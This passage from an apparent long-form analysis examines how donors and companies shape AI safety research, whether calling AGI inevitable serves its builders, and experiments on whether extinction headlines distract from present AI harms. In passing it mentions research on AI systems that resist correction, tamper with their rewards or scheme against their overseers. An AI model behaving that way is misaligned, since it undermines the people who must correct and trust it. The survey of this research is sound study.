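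A donor can change a field just by hiring people who already want to work on a topic. Suppose there are 950 AI researchers, none of whom work on alignment, and a donor hires 50 programmers who wanted to work on it but couldn't find anyone to pay them. Alignment goes from nothing to 5% of the field, though no researcher has changed topic. Critics could rightly say that the money altered the balance of research, but not that it drew people away from studying bias.

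Comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out would separate the two explanations. Suppose both groups had devoted 40% of their papers to alignment before the donor announced the grants. The table shows three hypothetical results two years later.

| Winners' papers on alignment | Near-misses' papers on alignment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | The grants changed what people studied |
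| 40% | 40% | The donor picked people who would have done the same work anyway |
| 40% | Few papers of any kind | The grants let people stay in research |

The starting figure has to come from before the announcement because some people may change topic to apply. The comparison also requires a list of proposals that narrowly missed funding. An agency that scores every proposal has such a list, but a foundation where one or two people decide may not.

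FTX's collapse ended researchers' funding for reasons unrelated to their work, but it is an imperfect test of whether money decides what gets researched. Open Phil invited the FTX Future Fund's grantees to apply to it if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community, so some may have exchanged one EA donor for another. The most informative cases would be people who lost their FTX money and found no replacement within the movement.

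One small case suggests that a research group can keep its agenda when its funding changes. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced a contest for new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It promised between $100,000 and $500,000 in prizes, then cancelled the contest. A commenter on the centre's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* thought the contest had lost its funding. The centre's *$250K in Prizes* describes a similar contest, which opened in March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. The loss of money seems to have delayed the project and reduced the prizes, but the centre's staff evidently still wanted benchmarks.

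### What safety researchers study

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found that worry about extinction does not dominate peer-reviewed AI safety research, which is evidence against the claim that it has taken over the field. They searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers, for a total of 2,783 candidates. They kept 383 after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

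They then sorted the papers into eight groups by the risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as when a program learns badly because some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included papers on machines that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and papers that discussed superintelligence and extinction directly.

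This result depends heavily on the word "robust", which brings in work by people such as engineers who study mislabelled photographs and may never have met anyone from the AI safety community or heard of its donors. When critics say that EA money shapes AI safety, they mean a smaller group, much of whose work appears on forums or as preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the forums and most preprints. Their search also ended in November 2023, just before the field grew rapidly. In the yearly count of safety preprints from the dataset of AI safety events released in July 2026, 78% of those from 2021 to 2025 appeared in 2024 and 2025.

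The review is therefore good evidence that many people make AI safer for reasons unrelated to extinction. It doesn't show what EA grantees study, because that would require sorting papers by who funded them.

Conference papers also show no sign of one side taking over. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers that used only the vocabulary of safety and 2,959 that used only the vocabulary of ethics. The counts are close partly because two of the twelve conferences they chose specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI. Still, the result would be surprising if donors had pushed ethics to the edge of academic AI research.

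Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in how far apart safety and ethics researchers are. They drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, then counted the links needed to get from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Only 16.9% of such pairs were within five links of each other. When they kept the same network but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure rose to 21.5%. The two groups are therefore somewhat further apart than chance would explain.

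The claim that contact between the groups depends on a tiny elite is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. Most of the finding comes from the fact that almost any network of researchers has a few prolific people in the middle.

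Separate donors could help keep the groups apart. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding as a cause, along with separate conferences and university departments, but did not measure it. Many papers name their funders in the acknowledgements, so another team could add funders to the same network. If researchers who moved from ethics to safety usually got EA money before changing topic, that would suggest steering, whereas if they usually got it afterwards, selection would be more likely.

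### When the employer decides

AI companies have more direct control over research than donors do, because they choose what their employees work on and what those employees may publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities. Its sample contains 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 deal with safety or reliability. The study splits credit for joint papers by author, so a company that supplied two of a paper's four authors is credited with half the paper.

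The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, and did little research on what happens once people start using them. Only 4% of their papers dealt with subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. The companies produced 8 papers on misinformation, while the universities produced 53. The companies also produced 6 papers on how models behave towards users or influence them, and the universities produced 16. None of those 22 papers covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

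These choices matter beyond the companies because other researchers read their work widely. The companies wrote 1,527 papers and the universities wrote 3,578, but other papers cited the companies' papers about 120,000 times and the universities' papers 79,000 times.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, which treats the model itself as the source of danger and so draws attention away from how people use it. The commercial explanation is easier to believe, because a company that studies whether its chatbot is addictive may produce evidence for future lawsuits against it.

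The ideological explanation fits the numbers less well. Google DeepMind wrote 63% of the companies' papers, while Anthropic, which has the closest ties to effective altruism, wrote only 4%. The share of company papers on neglected subjects, also 4%, therefore mostly reflects Google's work. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%. To blame ideology, Strauss and colleagues would need to show that Anthropic neglects these subjects more than Microsoft or Meta does.

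Both percentages are probably too low. Strauss and colleagues identified the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The medical keywords included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could miss a study of people asking a chatbot about their symptoms.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* uses a former OpenAI employee's account to show how a company can influence its researchers. The employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and few were about whether it was right. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on something they can't publish.

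This is steering in the strict sense, since people avoided work they might otherwise have done. The evidence is anonymous testimony about one company, so it can't establish how common the practice is, but it is more direct than most of the evidence against EA donors. Holly Elmore, for example, complains that Coefficient Giving refused to fund her group, which is an accusation of selection rather than steering.

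### Grants and papers out of step

If donors decided what people study, the topics with the most grant money should usually have the most papers. The compiler of the July 2026 dataset compared the itemised grants for each topic with the number of preprints about it and found a poor match. The clearest mismatch is in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, which received about $1 million of the $764 million in itemised grants. It had 37 times as many papers as would be expected from that funding at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

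Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has no itemised grants at all, and its growth probably owes more to the companies that sell chatbots.

| Topic | Itemised grants | Preprints in 2021 | Preprints in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1 million | 69 | 657 | 10 times |
| RLHF and related methods | None recorded | 25 | 1,777 | 71 times |
| AI safety as a whole | $764 million | 351 | 3,813 | 11 times |

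Funding also grew faster than research output in other areas. Grants for governance, which covers laws, standards and institutions for AI, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and the number of papers did not keep up. The same was true of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers that grew out of Yudkowsky's institute. If funding alone determined how much research was done, both areas would have produced more papers.

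The mismatch is a reason to doubt that grants control the field, but several gaps in the data could explain much of it. The dataset contains only part of what Coefficient Giving has given, so the true interpretability figure is probably higher than $1 million. It also classes $326 million, or 43% of the itemised total, as field-building, and that money can support fellows who write interpretability papers.

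The grant figures also leave out company salaries and investors' money. Goodfire, a start-up that works on interpretability, raised $50 million from investors in one round, about 50 times the total of the itemised grants for interpretability. Research costs also vary. A student with one good computer can analyse a small public model and write a paper about it, whereas a policy institute needs staff and may publish its work as reports that aren't counted.

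The paper count is itself uncertain. The person who compiled it first searched for "interpretability" alone, which caught papers from almost all of machine learning. Switching to narrower terms cut the count several-fold. Different search terms could also change the factor of 37 a lot.

Some people in the field believe money made interpretability fashionable. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as calling the surge of interest "misguided" and attributing it to the views of Anthropic's leaders "and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for supervisors had pushed some academics who study language software into the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

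If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, some academics did choose their topics for the funding, or at least gave their existing work a more fashionable name. But interpretability doesn't seem to have displaced other kinds of safety research, since the number of interpretability papers grew slightly more slowly than the number of safety papers as a whole between 2021 and 2025.

### Leaving the university behind

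Safety researchers built much of their field outside universities, partly because universities did not want it. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Saphra compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Researchers who left academia gained access to more money and could work faster. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any computer science department could afford. Academic publishing was also too slow for people who expected human-level AI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is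 like three years elsewhere. A researcher who posts on LessWrong can get detailed comments much sooner.

Nonprofits such as Apollo and Redwood can choose projects without asking a company's lawyers, and their staff don't have to spend years getting a doctorate or tenure. But most of these groups came to depend on EA donors because government agencies had little interest in alignment.

They got less criticism from outsiders. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. A more serious warning concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who are supposed to control it. A paper described in Transformer compares this work to studies of ape language 50 years ago, when confirmation bias and insularity led researchers astray. The paper points out that a small, overlapping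 set of people wrote most of the papers on scheming, and that they belong to a close community that already expected AGI soon. It takes the risk seriously and calls for stronger evidence for that reason.

Personal ties make the problem worse. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a new research team, said it was much easier to judge someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors who have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. These are reasonable ways to save time, but they favor people who already think and talk like the members.

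Peer review has flaws. Reviewers work unpaid, and some now have ChatGPT do the job, a practice that the organisers of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, have condemned. A good comment on LessWrong may well be more useful than a careless review. But anonymous conference reviewers usually have no connection with the donor who paid for a paper. In AI safety, the people who award a grant, hire the researcher and judge the result may be friends or have worked for one another, so a weak idea can survive for a long time even if everyone is honest.

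*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes to replace some of this trust with formal rules. Researchers would have to share their materials publicly and disclose what happened when people tried to break their systems. Outsiders could then check a claim without knowing anyone involved. The rules would be a clear improvement, but they would work only if outsiders had the time and money to check claims.

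The number of safety researchers whose jobs don't depend on donors may grow. Saphra says that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, where many students want to study it. Professors with permanent jobs can publish a result that disappoints a donor without risking their salaries, while a researcher at a small nonprofit may have to ask the same donor for next year's pay.

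## Does treating general AI as inevitable help the companies that build it?

Treating AGI as inevitable helps the companies that build it. Most directly, it gives a company that fears the technology a reason to build it anyway. Critics say the idea also attracts investors, makes politicians defer to the industry and weakens oversight. The evidence that it attracts investors is fairly good, while the evidence that it weakens oversight is mixed.

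People call AGI inevitable in three senses. Some are making a forecast, like an engineer who puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%. Others argue that because someone will build AGI, careful people should build it first. Talk of inevitability can also close off debate, as when officials discuss how to prepare for AGI and nobody asks whether companies should be building it.

The forecast that someone will eventually build general AI will prove right or wrong in time. The premise is narrower, because it concerns what would happen if one particular company stayed out. Talk of inevitability can do harm even if the forecast is right, since a parliament would still have to decide whether to allow general AI to be built this year.

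### The argument for careful builders

AI developers have used a version of this argument since at least 2018:

1. AGI could do enormous good or enormous harm.
2. If careful people stay out, someone else will build it anyway.
3. The people at the front of the field have the most influence over how safe it is.
4. So careful people should be at the front.

OpenAI's 2018 charter states the conclusion, saying the company had to be on the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The charter calls the timeline uncertain and never says outright that someone else would build AGI. But the conclusion makes little sense without that assumption, which is step 2, because a worried company could wait if AGI would come only when OpenAI built it.

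OpenAI feared a late race to AGI with no time for precautions, so it also promised in the charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) makes no such promise. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The old promise was hard to enforce, since OpenAI would have decided for itself which rivals shared its values. But it was the part of the charter most likely to slow a race, and without it OpenAI has a weaker claim to be competing for the sake of safety.

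Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justifies building large models mainly by the needs of safety research. Anthropic says that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. It also expects that if large models are very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it. This argument depends on large models being inevitable, since nobody needs a way to make them safe unless someone is going to build them.

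Anthropic was less certain in 2023 than its critics suggest. It wrote that progress might slow or halt and that its whole view might be "completely wrongheaded". It thought the trends supported a more than 10% chance that developers would build broadly human-level AI within a decade. It also said that if safety proved unsolvable, nobody should develop very advanced systems, and its own job would be to sound the alarm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, still describes building AI conditionally, as a calculated bet that makes sense "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

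In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, and that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped.

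The claim that AGI is inevitable is too strong if it refers to this decade. In 2023, Anthropic attributed rapid progress to the computation behind the largest models, which was growing tenfold a year. That growth happens only if companies keep buying chips. Amodei also thinks that export controls on chips could hold authoritarian countries back for a few years. AGI might be inevitable in the long run, but governments can affect when it comes and who gets it first. Eight months after calling a slowdown untenable, Amodei called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the two positions are hard to reconcile.

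### How likely does AGI have to be?

Suppose a cautious company is deciding whether to try to build AGI. If it stays out, AGI arrives with probability *p*, and its arrival carries a 20% risk of disaster. If the company joins, AGI is certain to arrive, but the company's influence cuts the risk to 15%.

*total risk if the company stays out = p × 20%*

*total risk if the company joins = 100% × 15% = 15%*

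Joining lowers the total risk only if *p* × 20% is more than 15%, which means that *p* has to be above 75%.

| Chance that AGI arrives without the company | Total risk if it stays out | Total risk if it joins | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | Join |
| 90% | 18% | 15% | Join |
| 75% | 15% | 15% | No difference |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | Stay out |
| 25% | 5% | 15% | Stay out |

The rows differ only in the chance that AGI arrives without the company, which is equally careful in all of them. The argument therefore depends on the premise that AGI is inevitable. Someone who thinks AGI is only likely, at 60% for instance, should want this company to stay out, however good its intentions.

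In his estimate of existential risk from AI, Ord gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving in the next century. He was forecasting for a world where companies were already trying to build it, so his 50% is not exactly *p*. But if *p* were anywhere near 50%, the company in the example should stay out. Gebru wrote in Wired that wealthy EA donors think AGI is likely inevitable, and some may, but Ord, one of the movement's founders, made a well-known case for worrying about AI without assuming that AGI is inevitable.

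The threshold also depends on how much safer the company makes AGI. If joining cuts the risk only from 20% to 18%, *p* has to exceed 90%. If the company is no safer than its rivals, joining can't lower the risk, even if AGI is certain. A cut of five percentage points is a lot to expect from one company among several, because it would have to persuade its rivals to copy its methods or governments to require them.

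Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead its rivals to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". His case depends on Anthropic having little effect on whether and when AGI arrives but a large effect on how safe it is. Both could be true, since a company could set a good example without building anything its rivals couldn't. But a company with enough influence to change its rivals' safety practices probably also influences how fast they develop AI.

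The example includes only disasters. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone who gives weight to those cures might favour joining at a lower *p*. That argument is respectable, but it no longer depends on the company being careful, and accelerationists who dismiss the danger also say AI will save lives.

### How joining can bring AGI closer

The example assumes that joining makes AGI certain, which may overstate one company's effect. If joining just makes AGI more likely, and the risks are still 20% and 15%, joining lowers the total risk only if it raises the chance of AGI by less than a third. For example, if AGI had a 60% chance of arriving without the company, its chance with the company would have to be below 80%.

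A new company can raise the chance that general AI gets built by training engineers who later work for rivals, showing investors that the technology sells, or publishing methods that others copy. It can also make competitors and governments afraid of falling behind.

Anthropic's account of its founders is a good example. In 2019 several of them helped develop scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add computation and data. Partly because of those results, their team at OpenAI led the effort to train GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. Safety was one motive, because they thought it would be easier to experiment with human values on a model that could read and write. But by training GPT-3 they also showed other companies what to build. Google researchers had published the underlying design in 2017, so another group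 might have trained a similar model soon afterwards, though nobody knows how soon.

Anthropic also held back at first, keeping the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. This supports the claim that when one company holds back, another goes ahead. But OpenAI's founders had also set out to build AGI carefully.

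Careful companies can therefore make the premise true for one another. Suppose four companies each reason that if they alone stay out, the other three will carry on and AGI will still have a 90% chance of arriving. On the figures above, staying out means a total risk of 18% and joining means 15%, so each company joins. If all four had stayed out, the chance of AGI might have been only 50% and the total risk 10%. They end up with the more dangerous outcome even though each was right about what would happen if it alone stayed out. To avoid this, they need an agreement or a law, and a chief executive who tells politicians that slowing down is impossible makes both harder to get.

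Joining can also do harm by bringing AGI sooner, even if it was certain to come eventually. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. By that reasoning, a company that brought AGI forward by a year or two may have greatly increased the danger. Amodei's partial answer is that delay in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, extra time is most valuable now, when competition is also fiercest.

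### What the companies gain from the talk

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that technology executives present AGI as the inevitable goal of progress while keeping the term vague enough to suit themselves. Alex Hanna is a sociologist at Gebru's institute, and Emily Bender is a linguist who co-wrote Gebru's paper on bias in language models. They point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. They say the promise of AGI attracts private investment and public money, and lets executives avoid accountability for how they use it.

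In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, explains how the promise of AGI could fulfil itself. O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". In this account, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers take jobs where the money is, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. AGI then gets nearer, while other kinds of AI research are left short of money and researchers.

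He is at least partly right about investors. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise describes AI's power to transform society as central to the companies' sales pitch. It cites the example of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up founded by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Investors valued the company at $30 billion in March 2025, when it had nothing on sale. That valuation is hard to explain unless they believed general AI was coming. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is weaker evidence, because Microsoft also got models to use in its own products.

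However, the inevitability of AGI alone is a weak argument for investing in a particular company. If rivals can build the same thing nearly as fast, competition should drive down prices and leave investors with modest returns. A company raising money needs investors to believe that AGI is coming and that this company in particular will profit from it. The claim that other companies could also build AGI is more useful for answering people who ask the company to stop.

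O'Sullivan also finds the usual forecast, that AGI will come in five to 20 years, suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to justify investing now but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. Researchers have made similar predictions since the 1950s, so there is good reason to be sceptical. But the objection about accountability doesn't fit the newest forecasts. In January 2026, Amodei said that powerful AI could be one or two years away. He allowed that it might take considerably longer, but readers can judge whether he was badly wrong without waiting 20 years.

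Critics also claim that people defer too much to the industry's own experts. Prospect, a British magazine, complained in October 2026 that interviewers accept frightening estimates from AI researchers without asking how they reached them. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter only gasped. Prospect blames both a habit of treating engineers as authorities on society and a story that makes technical progress seem inevitable.

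The complaint about interviewers is fair, because a person who knows how to train a model has no special knowledge of how governments or markets will respond to it. It is less clear that deferring to such people helps the companies. That autumn's alarm began when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Journalists believed this accusation against his former employers partly because he was an insider.

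Talk of AGI as inevitable may also change which policies seem possible. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp describe how the speculative assumption that AGI will exist becomes a fixed constraint on every other decision. A government that accepts this assumption will ask how quickly it can supply electricity for new data centres, whereas one that sees AGI as one of several outcomes it could encourage or prevent can first ask whether it wants the systems those data centres would train.

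Müller and Spielkamp add that risks from superintelligence cost companies nothing in the near term, because either the technology stays under control and profits are safe, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. That is true of the risk itself, but attempts to reduce it do cost companies money. If a regulator delays a model by six months because it failed a safety test, the company that made it loses a great deal of money.

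The record on regulation is mixed too. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in 2025, that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had its strongest provisions on large models and future systems. But those provisions made the biggest developers share technical information with the government, which made them more accountable than before. Amodei notes that two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Those laws, at least, do not protect large companies by burdening small ones.

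In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all suit Anthropic and leave the industry to police itself, whereas bank supervisors, for example, have power only because the law puts them in place.

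Karpf is right about the banks, but he overstates how far Amodei relies on self-regulation. Amodei's plan asks governments to require other leading companies to accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic has volunteered to do. It is fairer to say he wants the state to enforce rules his own company has written, which would give Anthropic a large advantage even if the rules were good.

Treating AGI as the goal of the whole field may also narrow what scientists work on. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) identifies six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to set good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse. It recommends pursuing many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead of one. If researchers insist on a shared goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings", though this is as vague as AGI.

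Many researchers seem to agree with the paper about priorities. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, an article by one of the paper's co-authors, cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The poll shows that AGI is a goal some people chose and others would not have, but it can't show that those who chose it will fail, because a few rich companies can build something most researchers would rather leave alone.

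### Safety advocates who think people can stop

Many of the people most worried about AGI reject the idea that it is inevitable. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay addressed to others in AI safety, who she thought had dismissed the option too quickly. She listed technologies that people have held back despite their possible value, including human cloning, geoengineering and some kinds of genetic research.

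Grace also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, the country that gets the weapon first gains an advantage. If AGI is likely to kill everyone, including its makers, building it first brings no advantage, and a company that understood this would want to stop even if its rivals continued. People race because they disagree about the danger, and evidence or argument might change their minds.

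Her examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely with AI. Few companies stood to make much money from cloning people, whereas Amodei expects AI to be worth trillions of dollars a year. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because governments want them badly. Treaties and pressure have kept the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine, though many more could have built a bomb. Inspectors can look for uranium plants, and could do the same for the very large data centres that leading models require, though more efficient training methods would make that harder.

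The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of advanced AI. In 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a warning that would be pointless if people had no choice about building it. Pause campaigners take a similar view. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Holly Elmore's PauseAI US organises protests for a halt.

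Critics who object to treating AGI as inevitable sometimes overlook proposals to stop it. Müller and Spielkamp cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time as a pessimistic example of technological determinism, but the article was headlined with a call to "shut it all down". Hanna and Bender, citing the same article, say that Yudkowsky might bomb a data centre that a superintelligence had taken over. In fact he proposed that governments be willing to destroy a data centre that broke an international ban, before any superintelligence existed. The proposal is alarming, but someone who thought AGI was inevitable would not make it.

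The charge of treating AGI as inevitable fits Amodei's January essay much better than it fits AI safety as a whole. The critics can reply that campaigners for a halt have less money and influence than the companies. If Coefficient Giving turns away groups that hope to prevent AGI, as Elmore alleges, its grants support the idea that AGI is inevitable, even if most safety researchers reject that idea.

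The response to Amodei's call for a slowdown tested the claim that others would never stop. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, while President Trump rejected it and China's Global Times attacked it as a way to hold China back. A chief executive risks little by supporting a slowdown if governments are going to say no. Still, the rivals Amodei had expected to carry on were at least willing to discuss slowing down together, and the firmest refusals came from governments.

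### Whether AGI is a myth

A forecast can be right even if the people making it profit from it, but it is sensible to discount their word and check whether people with nothing to gain agree. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Yudkowsky wants to shut the industry down, yet both expect machines to surpass people. Their agreement with the companies shows that the forecast is more than marketing, though it doesn't prove the forecast right.

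Some critics go further and deny that AGI is a real prospect. Hanna and Bender wrote in June 2025 that the term does not refer to any particular imminent technology, and that chatbots are proficient only at predicting words from other words. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, called AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Prospect argued in October 2026 that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

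By late 2026 this description of AI's abilities was out of date. Developers begin training a language model by having it predict words, but the resulting skills include programming, mathematics and breaking into computers. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes proving unsolved theorems, writing difficult software from scratch and working alone for days. Models had clearly done the first of these and were writing much of the leading companies' code. AlphaFold2 remains a great success for a specialised program, but Prospect was wrong to treat it as typical.

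The critics have a stronger case when they say that AGI is badly defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, much of which is physical, such as nursing and building, whereas Amodei's version has no body. Prospect points out that the usual definitions keep the abilities that companies can measure and sell, and leave out others, such as empathy. A model could therefore count as AGI under one definition and fall well short under another, which makes the term a bad basis for a law or a contract. But a vague definition doesn't make AGI a myth, just as mountains are real even though geographers have no agreed height at which a hill becomes one.

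Calling AGI a myth also weakens the case for refusing to build it. If nobody can make such a machine, there is no need to forbid it, and the only remaining complaint is that companies are raising money on a false promise. That complaint gets weaker each time a model does something that critics had said was out of reach. The argument that AGI is not inevitable does not weaken in this way. A company whose models can solve famous problems and attack computers has more to justify when it trains the next one, and it can defend itself by saying that someone else would do it only if that is true.

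## Does worry about extinction take attention from present harms?

Reading about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about the harm AI does now. Hardly anyone has measured whether fear of extinction takes research money or lawmakers' time away from that harm, so that question is harder to answer.

A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature made the charge that worry about extinction distracts from present harms, and told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The distraction could take several forms. A newspaper reader might stop worrying about biased hiring software, a donor might fund alignment research instead of a study of that software, and a senator might spend limited committee time on superintelligence.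 Even if readers worry about both problems, donors may not fund work on both.

### What frightening headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, on how such narratives affect readers. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

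One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same for every group. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

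| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Clear after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
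| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce a few striking results by chance.

Five of the six ratings of present harms in the table went up with the extinction headlines, though mostly by too little to rule out chance. The ratings should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of worry. The sixth rating did fall, by 0.42 points in the second experiment, but the larger third experiment did not repeat the drop. The range of plausible effects in the third experiment, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distracting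 effect remains possible but a large one looks unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

A survey experiment like this can't show what happens when people have to choose between harms. Participants rated each harm separately and could give all of them high scores, whereas editors have limited front-page space and foundations have limited budgets. Participants also answered after reading five headlines, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of three years of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

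Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, went further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support Hoes's more cautious claim.

### Taking the argument apart

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects and therefore distracts from the harm AI causes today. They ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone.

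| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
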